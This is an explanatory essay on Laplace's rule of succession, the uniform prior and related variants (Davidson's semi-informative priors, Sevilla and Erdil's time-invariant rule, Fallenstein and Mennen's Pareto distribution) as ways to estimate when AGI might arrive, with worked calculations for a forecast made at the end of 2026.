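# Laplace's rule of succession and uninformative priors for when AGI will arrive

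## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance that an event will happen next time, based on how often it has happened and how often it has failed to happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the eighteenth century, and his best-known example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Since at least 2013, forecasters have used the rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means, roughly, software that can do any mental work a person can do. Researchers have been trying to build it since 1956 without success. At the end of 2026 that makes seventy years without AGI, and the rule then gives a chance of roughly one in seventy that it will arrive in the year ahead.

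The easiest way to estimate a chance from a record is usually to divide the successes by the attempts. A basketball player who has made 30 of her last 100 free throws has about a 30 percent chance of making the next one. But if there have been no successes, this method gives a chance of zero, whether there has been one failure or seventy. Someone who used it at the end of 1957 would have been certain, after a single year, that AGI would not arrive in 1958. That certainty is a mistake, because every technology that now exists had a record of nothing but failure until it first worked.

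Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) makes the same point about an event that has always happened. Someone who has seen the sun rise three times and uses the observed fraction as the probability must be 100 percent sure of a fourth sunrise, which three sunrises don't justify. The error hardly matters after millions of trials, because the right answer is then very close to zero or one anyway, but it matters more after only seventy.

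### Trials, priors and updating

Suppose someone is fishing at a lake she has never visited. Each cast is a trial, an attempt that either succeeds or fails, and the chance of a catch, p, is the same on every cast. She doesn't know p because she doesn't know how many fish the lake holds or whether they like her bait. But she can list the values p might have and decide how much weight to put on each. The weights she chooses before casting are her prior.

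In this simplified example with invented numbers, she considers only three values of p and gives each a third of the weight. Her chance of a catch on the first cast is the average of the three, about 20 percent. She casts ten times and catches nothing. She then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate new weights, called her posterior. She multiplies each old weight by the probability of ten empty casts if that value of p were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

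| Possible value of p | Weight before | Probability of ten empty casts | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1/10 | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 90% | 72% |

She averages again with the new weights and gets a chance of about 3.5 percent for the eleventh cast. That is far lower than 20 percent but, unlike the simple fraction, it isn't zero. The true p is the same as it was in the morning, and only her estimate has changed. Davidson likewise describes his own forecasts as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

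Her estimate can never fall below 1 percent, because 1/100 is the smallest value on her list. It would be almost exactly 1 percent after a hundred empty casts and still 1 percent after a million. A better prior would cover every value from 0 to 1.

If she had kept records from similar lakes, she could use them to decide how to spread the weight over all those values. If she has no relevant information, she might pick a prior by a formal rule, such as treating all the possibilities symmetrically. Statisticians call the result an uninformative prior. Laplace's rule uses the uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. Other priors are also candidates for expressing ignorance, though the uniform prior seems the obvious choice, and the man who first used it had doubts about it.

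### The sunrise problem

After the English clergyman Thomas Bayes died, his friend Richard Price found an essay among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society, which published it in 1763. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes considered what one can conclude about the chance of an event knowing only how many times it has happened and failed to happen.

Bayes's model was a level table. Someone throws a ball onto the table, draws a line through the place where it stops, and then throws a second ball repeatedly. An observer who doesn't know where the line is hears only how often the second ball stopped on a given side of it. The uniform prior is correct for the table because the line is equally likely to be anywhere, which makes the chance of the ball stopping on that side equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

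Using the uniform prior for an event in nature requires an argument. Bayes argued that someone who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes over another. In ten trials, for example, each of the eleven possible totals, from zero to ten, should seem equally likely. The uniform prior makes them equally likely. According to Price, Bayes had at first meant to assume this prior outright, but came to think that not everyone would find it reasonable, so he moved his defence of it into a separate note.

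Price introduced the sunrise example in an appendix of worked cases. He imagined a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun go down and has no idea whether it will return. After it has returned once, Price gave odds of 3 to 1 that a further return is more likely than not. The odds rise to 7 to 1 after two returns and 15 to 1 after three. These are odds that the chance of a return is better than even, not the chance of a sunrise tomorrow, which Laplace's rule puts at two in three after one return. Price added that no finite number of returns could produce absolute certainty, and that his deductions assume "a previous total ignorance of nature". A person who has already noticed that nature is generally regular can reasonably expect the next sunrise after seeing only a few.

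In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), Laplace asks the more direct question of what the chance is on the next occasion. He uses the angler's method, which is to work out how probable each possible cause is given the record, multiply that probability by the chance of the next event under that cause, and add up the results. He starts with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The urn must hold either two white balls or one of each colour, and Laplace treats these hypotheses as equally likely at the start. Two white draws are certain in the first case and have a chance of 1/4 in the second, so the posterior probabilities are 4/5 for two white balls and 1/5 for one of each colour. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

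He then replaces the two hypotheses with every value of p from 0 to 1, equally weighted, which gives the rule of succession. If an event has happened on all n occasions, the chance that it happens again is (n+1)/(n+2). Laplace dated the beginning of recorded history to five thousand years ago, which he counted as 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 in favor of the sun rising tomorrow.

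The naturalist Buffon had proposed a different rule, in which the chance that the sun fails to rise halves with each sunrise. After the same ten sunrises, Buffon's rule gives a 1 in 1,024 chance that the sun fails to appear, while Laplace's gives 1 in 12. Laplace thought, probably correctly, that Buffon hadn't understood how to reason from past events to their causes.

Later critics ridiculed Laplace for the sunrise calculation, but they tended to skip his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons and "sees that nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". So Laplace thought 1,826,214 to 1 was the right bet for someone who knew only the list of past sunrises, not for an astronomer or himself.

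### AGI and the Dartmouth workshop

To apply this to AGI, we have to define what counts as a success. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task, without costing more than a person doing the same work. A system that matches people but costs ten times as much would therefore not count. A collection of narrower programs would qualify if together they covered the tasks.

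One also needs a date from which to count failures. The usual choice, though open to debate, is 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College for a summer workshop that most accounts treat as the beginning of AI as a field. The organisers' proposal rested on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. These goals are close to a description of AGI, so it seems fair to say that the field has been trying to build it from the start.

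The newcomer in Price's story has seen only successes, while an observer of AI has seen only failures. The same arithmetic works for both because the uniform prior treats success and failure alike. After n years without AGI, the chance that it doesn't arrive next year equals the chance that the sun rises tomorrow after rising on each of the past n days.

### Why leave out how AI works

Laplace's warning also applies to AGI forecasts, and it looks like a serious problem. Forecasters know what current systems can do, how much companies spend on them, and how fast they have improved, so it is unclear why anyone would want an estimate that ignores all of this.

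Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only how much labour and computing power had gone into AI research, and that AGI did not yet exist. He asks what chance that person should give to AGI by some later year. The Laplace calculation uses even less information, only the number of years and the fact of failure. Other forecasting methods require estimates of what steps remain, or what percentage of the way researchers have come since 1956. These are difficult to estimate, and experts who look at the same systems disagree. Davidson wants to know what it would be reasonable to believe before taking a position on them. Psychologists call this an outside view, meaning a judgement based on the general class a project belongs to rather than the details of its plan.

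The result is a starting point that other evidence can move. After seventy years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of exactly 1 in 72 for the coming year, or odds of 1 to 71. Suppose a forecaster studies the latest systems and judges that what she sees is three times as probable if AGI is a year away as it would be if AGI were further off. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 71, or about 4 percent. If she had judged the evidence a third as probable instead, she would have ended up near 0.5 percent. The factor of three is made up, and choosing a real one is hard, but forecasters who start from the same figure can trace their disagreement to this factor. The starting figure already includes the seventy years without AGI, so lowering it because "they have been promising this for decades" would count the same fact twice.

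The starting probability can still matter when the evidence is strong. Evidence that favours AGI next year by a factor of 100 raises a starting probability of 1 in 72 to 58 percent, but raises one of 1 in 300 only to 25 percent.

A better objection is that the method discards too much evidence. It excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how quickly researchers are approaching it, which Davidson concedes is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021, he thought this exclusion made his framework's near-term chances too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The same kind of evidence would raise the estimate if systems got much closer.

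### Earlier uses of the rule for AGI

The idea of treating AGI this way predates Davidson. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used Laplace's rule as one of several arguments for a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, over waiting times. According to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were predicting when AGI would start "taxiing to the runway", meaning when people could see clearly how much work was left, rather than when it would take off. The rule also came up occasionally in informal discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Davidson's report, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in March 2021, gave the calculation its fullest treatment. With 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, he got a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 percent for AGI by the end of 2036. He presented these numbers mainly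 to criticise them, and most of the report builds a replacement that starts from a much lower chance of success. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a visual guide to his framework, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*.

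## How seventy failed years become one chance in seventy-two

The angler considered only three possible values of p. Laplace's rule extends her calculation to every value from 0 to 1, counting each year since 1956 as a cast and AGI as the catch. It assumes that p has been the same every year and that nobody knows what it is. The figures for the end of 2026 were calculated from the formulas for this report and are not anyone's published forecast.

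### From a flat prior to 1/(n + 2)

Because p can take infinitely many values, the prior is a curve, and the weight on any range of values is the area under the curve over that range. The uniform prior is a flat line at height 1, so values of p below 1 percent start with 1 percent of the weight, and values above 10 percent start with 90 percent.

If the chance of success in any year is p, the chance of failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply the flat line by (1 − p)^n and rescale the result so that the total area is 1 again. The area under (1 − p)^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so rescaling means multiplying by n + 1. The posterior is therefore the curve

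(n + 1)(1 − p)^n

Statisticians call this curve Beta(1, n + 1). Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1, each defined by two numbers, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

The chance of success next year is the average of p under the posterior, which is n + 1 times the area under p(1 − p)^n. Since p equals 1 − (1 − p), that area is the area under (1 − p)^n minus the area under (1 − p)^(n+1). These two areas are 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 2), so their difference is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Multiplying by n + 1 gives 1/(n + 2).

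Zabell (1989) gives the general form, in which the chance of success on the next trial, after r successes in m trials, is (r + 1)/(m + 2). For AGI at the end of 2026, r is 0 and m is 70, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives the posterior after n sunrises as Beta(n + 1, 1), the mirror image of the posterior for AGI after n years without it.

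The 1/72 is an average over a wide range of values of p. After seventy failures, values below 1 percent have 51 percent of the weight, and values above 10 percent have only about 0.06 percent. The middle 90 percent of the weight lies between about 0.07 and 4.1 percent a year. So seventy failures are strong evidence against a high p, but weak evidence for choosing between one chance in fifty and one in five hundred.

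Bayes's table gives the same answer without calculus. Suppose the first ball stops at a random point on the table, and let p be its distance from the left edge as a fraction of the table's width. Each later ball stands for a year, and AGI arrives that year if the ball stops to the left of the first one. Seventy balls have all stopped to the right, so the first ball is the leftmost of the 71. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the 72 places in the left-to-right order, and only the leftmost place is to the left of the first ball, so the chance that AGI arrives that year is one in 72.

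### One virtual success and one virtual failure

A shorter way to remember the formula is to imagine two trials before 1957, one success and one failure, and then take the fraction of all trials that succeeded. With the 70 failed years added, the record is one success in 72 trials. The imaginary trials are called virtual observations, an idea that Davidson traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

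The calculation works because updating a beta distribution only requires counting. According to Random Services, an online probability text, each success adds one to the distribution's first number and each failure adds one to its second. The average is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Seventy failures therefore turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1, 71), which has an average of 1/72. In general, if the prior has *a* virtual successes and *b* virtual failures, the chance of success after *n* real failures is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

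A virtual failure has the same effect as a real one. Someone who started today with no record, but with one virtual success and 71 virtual failures, would agree with the Laplace forecaster about 2027 and every later year.

Epoch AI justifies the virtual trials by saying that if we know both outcomes are possible, it is as if we had already seen one of each. This helps us remember the rule but isn't much of an argument for it, because knowing that both outcomes are possible is no reason to add one of each rather than ten. With ten of each, the chance in the first year would still have been one half, but after seventy failures it would be 10/90, or one in nine. Adding one of each comes from the uniform prior, and Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from an assumption of ignorance about p but doesn't justify that assumption. Other priors meant to express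 ignorance add different numbers.

### The chance by a given year

To get the chance of AGI within several years, we multiply the chances of failure in each year and subtract the result from 1. The chance of failure in 2027 is 71/72. If 2027 does fail, the record has 71 failures, so the chance of failure in 2028 is 72/73, and so on. For the ten years to the end of 2036, the product is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81

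Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or 12.3 percent. In general, after n failures the chance of success within the next t years is t/(n + 1 + t).

The balls show why the formula is so simple. After ten more throws there are 81 balls on the table, and AGI has arrived if the leftmost is one of the ten new ones. Each new ball has one chance in 81 of being the leftmost, so the chance that AGI has arrived is 10 in 81.

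| By the end of | Years ahead | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 2031 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 2036 | 10 | 12.3% |
| 2050 | 24 | 25.3% |
| 2097 | 71 | 50% |
| 2126 | 100 | 58.5% |
| 2665 | 639 | 90% |

The cumulative chance reaches one half after n + 1 more years, which puts the median at the end of 2097. This gives the rule of thumb that something which hasn't happened for seventy years has an even chance of not happening for about another seventy. The upper half of the distribution is much more spread out than the lower half. The chance takes 71 years to reach 50 percent and another 568 to reach 90 percent.

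Davidson's 20 percent for AGI by the end of 2036 comes from the same calculation with 64 failures. He printed the product 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 and rounded it to 0.8. That product has seventeen factors, but the years 2021 to 2036 need only sixteen, ending with 80/81. The correct product is 65/81, or 0.802, and the printed one is 65/82, or 0.793. Both round to 0.8, so the error doesn't affect his result. The formula also reproduces his 61 percent for AGI by 2120, since 100/165 is 60.6 percent.

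Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20 percent to 12.3 percent, mostly because the deadline is six years closer. The chance of AGI within ten years falls only from 10/75, or 13.3 percent, to 12.3 percent, because six more failures add little evidence to the first sixty-four.

Epoch AI updated the count to 65 failures in 2022, which gives a probability of 1/67, but no published forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the rule to AGI with a new count. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper that reviews AI forecasts, cites Davidson's 2021 work without redoing the calculation. It calls the work an "outside view" prediction and contrasts it with forecasts built on an explicit model of how AI develops.

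### Why the average wait is infinite

The median wait is 71 years, but the shape of the posterior makes the average wait infinite.

If we knew p, the average wait would be 1/p years, which is 100 years if p is 1 percent and 10,000 years if p is 0.01 percent. Since we don't, we have to average the waits using the posterior weights. The posterior curve is highest at p = 0, so it gives some weight to chances so small that the wait would be enormous. Values of p between one in a million and one in 100,000 have less than a tenth of a percent of the weight, but they add about 163 years to the average. Values between one in ten million and one in a million have a tenth as much weight and waits ten times as long, so they add about another 163 years. Every further tenfold step down adds the same amount, without end, so the average wait is infinite.

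Capping the wait also shows this. If we count any wait longer than a thousand years as exactly a thousand, the average is about 193 years. With a cap of a million years, it is about 679. The average keeps growing as the cap rises, though very slowly, while the median stays at 71.

*On Bernoulli trials with unequal harmonic success probabilities* (2022) describes the same behaviour more generally. It studies trials whose chance of success falls in inverse proportion to their number in the sequence, and finds that the first success tends to come either very early or very late. Laplace's rule is one example, because it gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the first three trials if all the earlier ones fail. Davidson found by simulation that the rule's forecasts soon come close to the long-tailed Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed. The match was very good after 14 failures,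 and after 64 he could hardly tell the curves apart.

Even though the average wait is infinite, a forecaster who uses the rule is certain that AGI will come eventually, provided that the trials continue, because the chance that it arrives within t years, t/(71 + t), approaches 1 as t grows. The average is useless as a forecast here because it depends entirely on what happens if people are still trying to build AGI after millions of years, which hardly matters to someone asking about 2036. The median and the chance by a given date don't have this problem.

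The uniform prior implies that AGI is certain to come eventually, which is questionable. It gives no weight to p being exactly 0, because a single point under a curve has no area. Arbital suggests that even in Laplace's time it would have been reasonable to give extra weight to the sun always rising and to the sun never rising. Similarly, Davidson's preferred model starts with a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible. Any such weight lowers every figure in the table.

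### Two shortcuts that give slightly higher answers

The ten-year chance is 12.3 percent, not the 13.9 percent you get by multiplying 1/72 by ten. Multiplying ignores that AGI can arrive for the first time in 2028 only if it didn't arrive in 2027. Over a hundred years, multiplying would give an impossible 139 percent.

A more careful forecaster would hold the yearly chance of failure at 71/72, raise it to the tenth power, and subtract the result from 1, which gives a 13.1 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. This method can never give more than 100 percent, but its answer is still too high because it treats 1/72 as the known value of p. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the nine additional failures will be further evidence that p is small, and the chance for 2036 should be 1/81.

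| Years ahead | Multiply 1/72 | Hold 1/72 fixed | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| 24 | 33.3% | 28.5% | 25.3% |
| 71 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 138.9% | 75.3% | 58.5% |

The second shortcut is common. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, publishes a spreadsheet formula that calculates a daily chance from Laplace's rule and applies it to every day left before a question closes. This is fine if the question closes soon. When the time left is a hundredth as long as the record, the shortcut gives a chance of 0.995 percent instead of 0.990 percent. But it is poor for forecasting AGI over the rest of the century, because the time left is longer than the record.

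### What kind of number 1/72 is

The figure of 1/72 is not a measured frequency. A life insurer can say that one in 72 people of a certain age died last year because it has counted the people and the deaths, but there is only one history of AI research, and AGI has not yet arrived in it. The figure is also not the true value of p, just as the angler's 3.5 percent wasn't.

Davidson explicitly treats the figure as the degree of belief of an imaginary rational person who knows that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, starts with a particular prior over that chance, and updates it correctly after each result. If AGI arrived in 2027, that wouldn't show that 1/72 was wrong for someone who knew only the record, since events with a 1-in-72 chance do sometimes happen.

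We can still describe a world in which 1/72 would be a frequency. Imagine 5,112 research projects, all started in 1956, whose yearly chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, 72 of them would still be unfinished after seventy years, and one of those 72 would succeed in the next year. Someone who thought AGI was like a project drawn at random from this collection should bet at Laplace's odds. But half the projects would have succeeded in their first year, and ambitious research doesn't usually succeed that quickly.

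## Counting in months, years or decades

To use Laplace's rule, a forecaster has to choose how long a trial lasts, and nothing about AI research makes a calendar year the right length. Davidson calls his choice of a year arbitrary and says he made it to keep the explanation simple. The choice hardly matters for a forecast made in 2026, but it would have mattered a great deal at the start of AI research.

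At the end of 1956 there were no failed trials to count, so the rule put the chance of success within the next t trials at t/(1 + t). If a forecaster had treated the next ten years as one trial, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in them. Davidson calculates that the chance rises to 83 percent with five two-year trials, 91 percent with ten yearly trials and 99 percent with 120 monthly trials. All four figures cover the same ten years, and the forecaster has the same information in each case.

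The figures differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, however long the trial lasts. This means even odds that AGI will take less than ten years if each trial is a decade, or less than a month if each trial is a month.

A flat prior on the monthly chance of AGI is also not a flat prior on the yearly chance. A year without AGI requires twelve months in a row without it, which is unlikely unless the monthly chance is small. If every monthly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, there is a 94 percent probability that the yearly chance is above one half. So a forecaster can't be ignorant about both in Laplace's sense, and has to choose which one gets the flat prior.

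### Why the choice hardly matters after seventy years

Suppose each trial lasts d years, and T years have gone by without success. The record then has T/d failures, and the next t years contain t/d trials. If we put these numbers into Laplace's formula, the chance of success in the next t years simplifies to

t/(T + d + t)

The trial length d appears only once in the formula, as d extra years added to the time that has actually passed. These extra years are the virtual failure, which lasts one trial. At the start, T is 0, so the denominator is just t + d and the choice of d matters most. After seventy years, changing d from one month to ten years raises the denominator for a ten-year forecast only from about 80 to 90.

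| Length of a trial | Next ten years, at the start | After 10 years without AGI | After 30 years | After 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83.3% | 45.5% | 23.8% | 12.2% |
| One year | 90.9% | 47.6% | 24.4% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99.2% | 49.8% | 24.9% | 12.5% |

The order of the rows never changes, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 49 percentage points to less than 1.5. Trials shorter than a month make almost no difference, because d is already close to zero.

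The forecasters now give similar chances of AGI arriving in the next decade, but at the start they would have given very different chances of going seventy years without it: 1 in 8 with ten-year trials, 1 in 71 with yearly trials and 1 in 841 with monthly trials. They agree now only because something happened that the person counting in months would have considered extremely unlikely, which should make us suspicious of her prior.

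### Ada and Byron

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron. Their instruments have recorded no earthquakes for ten years, and they need to estimate the chance that the next ten will be quiet too. Ada treats the past decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half.

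Ada and Byron disagree more than the AGI forecasters do because their record covers only one of Ada's trials. Sevilla and Erdil trace the disagreement to what the two believed before they looked at the instruments. Ada's prior probability of a quiet decade was 1/2, while Byron's was only 1/11. Ten quiet years narrowed their disagreement but didn't remove it.

Sevilla and Erdil think the answer shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides up the same observations. They therefore look for a prior that gives the same answer in any unit, instead of having Ada and Byron agree on one.

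### A rate instead of a chance per trial

They first get rid of trials by modeling earthquakes as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment and the average number of events per unit of time, called the rate, stays constant. You can picture this as cutting each year into a huge number of instants, all with the same tiny chance of an earthquake. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With a rate of 1/100 per year, the chance of at least one event in the next year is 0.995 percent.

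Rates are easier than probabilities to convert between time units. An average of one event per month is twelve per year, but a 50 percent chance per month can't be multiplied by twelve to get the chance per year. A rate can also exceed 1, so its prior has to cover all positive numbers, not just those between 0 and 1.

The second step is to require the prior to stay the same when the unit changes. Suppose two forecasters use the same formula for their prior, but one measures rates per year and the other per month. The formula gives some weight to rates between 1 and 10, which means 1 to 10 events a year for the first forecaster and 12 to 120 events a year for the second. For the two to have the same beliefs, these ranges must have equal weight. The same is true for every other unit, so any two ranges with the same ratio between top and bottom must have equal weight. For example, the range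 from 1 to 10 gets as much weight as the range from 100 to 1,000 or from 0.001 to 0.01.

Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. If f(λ) is the height of the prior curve, a change of unit by a factor c leaves the curve unchanged only if c·f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the curve must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior is on the rate at which AGI arrives, and a log-uniform prior on the date of arrival gives different numbers.

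There are infinitely many tenfold ranges above any rate and infinitely many below it, so the total weight is infinite. Such a prior is improper, and a forecaster can use it only if the evidence makes the total weight finite. Observing S successes in T years does this if S is at least 1. The chance of no further success in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

Sevilla and Erdil try this on earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or more. Writing in mid-2022, they use the last three, in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and get a 62 percent chance of another before 2030. They measure time from the first of the three, so they don't count it as a success. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76 percent. When they use the last fourteen, going back to 1906, their method gives 55.6 percent, compared with 60.5 percent from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. A few successes are enough to make the choice of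 prior fairly unimportant, but the record for AGI has none.

### What goes wrong with no successes

Seventy years without AGI are strong evidence against high rates. If the rate were one per year, the chance of that happening would be about 4 in 10^31. But we can't use the record to distinguish between one per million years and one per billion years, because seventy years without AGI are almost certain under either rate. The log-uniform prior gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight, and there is no lowest range. So the weight near zero is still infinite after the update, and any finite weight on higher rates is negligible by comparison.

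We can see this by setting a floor on the possible rates and then lowering it. If we exclude rates below one per million years, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 1.5 percent. If we exclude only rates below one per billion years, it is about 0.8 percent. As the floor approaches zero, so does this chance, and with no floor the formula gives a 100 percent chance that AGI never arrives. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd. It is the same mistake as dividing zero successes by seventy attempts, made with a much more sophisticated method.

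They offer two ways around it. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, is to go back to Laplace's rule and let the trials become infinitely short. They divide the elapsed time T into N equal trials, all failures, and work out the chance of no success in the next t years. As N grows, the chance approaches

T/(T + t), which is the same as (1 + t/T)^(−1)

The formula with d gives the same result if we set d to zero. Ada and Byron would both now say one half, because the time ahead equals the time elapsed.

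The second way uses a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Sevilla and Erdil consider only programs that print some number k of zeros, standing for failures, and then print ones forever. Each program is the number k written in a binary code that also shows where the number ends. A standard code of this kind gives each program a weight of roughly 1/k². After N zeros, only programs with k of at least N are still possible, and their total weight is about 1/N. The programs that print at least fN more zeros have a total weight of about 1/((1 + f)N). Dividing the second total by the first gives 1/(1 + f), the same formula as before, since f is the time ahead as a fraction of the time elapsed.

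The agreement between the two methods, which Sevilla and Erdil treat as a reason to recommend the formula, is weaker evidence than it looks because the weight of 1/k² depends on the code. Some codes are more compact for large numbers, and with these the weight falls only slightly faster than 1/k. With one of them, the Elias delta code, and time counted in days, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is under 3 percent instead of about 12.5 percent. This code's forecasts also change with the unit of time, which the method was supposed to prevent. Sevilla and Erdil also assume that a one eventually appears. Without that assumption, as they point out, the program that prints zeros forever gains more and more weight as the failures continue.

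### The virtual success does most of the work

A third derivation makes the formula's main assumption easier to see. It uses a flat prior on the rate λ instead of a log-uniform one. After T years without success, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λT), and the area under that curve is 1/T. Another t years without success would reduce the area to 1/(T + t). The chance of going those t years without success is the second area divided by the first, or T/(T + t).

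With no successes, Sevilla and Erdil's rule is equivalent to a flat prior on the rate, λ. The flat prior gives the range from 1 to 10 events per year ten times as much weight as the range from 0.1 to 1, while the log-uniform prior gives them equal weight. Multiplying the log-uniform curve by λ produces the flat prior, and observing one success has the same effect. So after seventy years with no AGI, the formula gives the same forecast as the log-uniform prior would give after seventy years in which AGI had arrived once.

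Sevilla and Erdil interpret the change as one virtual success and say that it artificially makes low rates unlikely. Because of the change, the original rule also gives the same forecast after no successes as after one, so they recommend adding the virtual success in every case. They also note that the change has the same effect as assuming we are equally likely to be observing at any point in the whole waiting period. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's argument from elapsed time starts from that assumption and leads to arithmetic of the same form.

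Requiring that the unit of time not matter can't justify adding exactly one virtual success. Any power of λ would also give forecasts that don't depend on the unit, because changing the unit only multiplies the whole curve by a constant, which disappears when we rescale the weights. For example, half a virtual success would give a 6.5 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years, whether we count in days or decades. Time-invariance therefore makes the choice of unit irrelevant, but it doesn't determine the number of virtual successes, which matters more for AGI.

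A longer record of failure doesn't make the choice of how many virtual successes to assume matter less. For a short period ahead, one virtual success gives about twice the chance of AGI that half a virtual success does, whether the record is seventy years long or a thousand. Sevilla and Erdil say that their rule is a poor guide if we had good reason to expect a long wait, but becomes safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. That is true of an initial expectation that AGI would take, say, fifty years, which makes little difference after a thousand years of failure, but not of the number of virtual successes.

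For AGI at the end of 2026, T is 70, so the new rule gives a 1/71 chance for 2027, or 1.41 percent, compared with 1/72, or 1.39 percent, under the yearly version of Laplace's rule. The chance by the end of 2036 rises from 12.3 to 12.5 percent, the chance by the end of 2050 rises from 25.3 to 25.5 percent, and the median moves from the end of 2097 to the end of 2096. These differences are too small to change anyone's view of whether Laplace's figures are too high. The new rule is worse than Laplace's when the record is very short, because the chance of success in any future period approaches 100 percent as T approaches zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast.

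### Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto distribution

The same curve had appeared in AGI forecasting nine years earlier, in the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed in 2013. Under this distribution, if an event hasn't happened by time T, the chance that the total wait exceeds a longer time x is (T/x)^α, where α controls how quickly the chance falls. If α is 1 and x is T + t, the chance is T/(T + t), so Davidson describes the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 as the continuous limit of Laplace's rule.

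One of Fallenstein and Mennen's three arguments for the distribution is dimensional analysis, which uses the units of the quantities in a problem to work out what form the answer can take. The chance of waiting another t years has no units. If the only other time we know is T, the years have to cancel, so the chance can depend only on the ratio t/T. If this is true at every point in the wait, the result is the Pareto distribution. The argument doesn't determine the exponent.

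Another argument connects the Pareto distribution to stable distributions, which keep their shape when we add independent quantities that follow them. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the best-known example, but all the others have long tails that fall off like a Pareto distribution. This would be relevant if AGI required many separate pieces of work, a few of which might take vastly longer than the rest. But someone who knows nothing about AGI has no particular reason to make this assumption about how long the pieces take. The remaining argument applies Laplace's rule to an unknown constant rate, which gives an exponent of 1 if the prior on the rate is flat.

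They applied the distribution to the start of taxiing, when the remaining work becomes clear, and not to AGI itself. This answers an objection to applying a formula like 1/71 directly to AGI, which is that we might see AGI coming. Davidson gives the example of a large civilisation on Mars. Nobody needs a prior to rule one out for next year, since there would be clear signs long in advance, but a prior could still help forecast when those signs will appear.

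A drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide whether taxiing has begun, meaning whether researchers can now see how much work is left. That is harder to agree on than whether AGI existed in 1990. A forecaster who thinks researchers can see this should stop using this distribution and estimate the remaining work. One who thinks researchers can't may continue counting failures, but should add some time between the start of taxiing and AGI.

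An AI-generated abstract of the paper in an online bibliography reports two of its forecasts, a 13 percent chance that taxiing starts within thirty years and a 20 percent chance that it starts between 40 and 90 years ahead. Both assume that taxiing hadn't started by 2013. The two figures can't come from the same Pareto curve. With an exponent of 1 and the 57 years that had passed since 1956, the chance for years 40 to 90 is 20 percent, but the chance within thirty years is 34 percent. An exponent low enough to give 13 percent within thirty years gives only about 11 percent for years 40 to 90. The abstract may have misreported one of the figures, or one of them may depend on a further assumption. Only the 20 percent figure fits the connection with Laplace's rule.

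MIRI quotes Fallenstein and Mennen as saying that a Pareto distribution should lead people to emphasize short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. With an exponent of 1 and 57 years elapsed, the median is another 57 years away, but taxiing still has a 15 percent chance of starting in the first ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years puts that chance below 1 percent.

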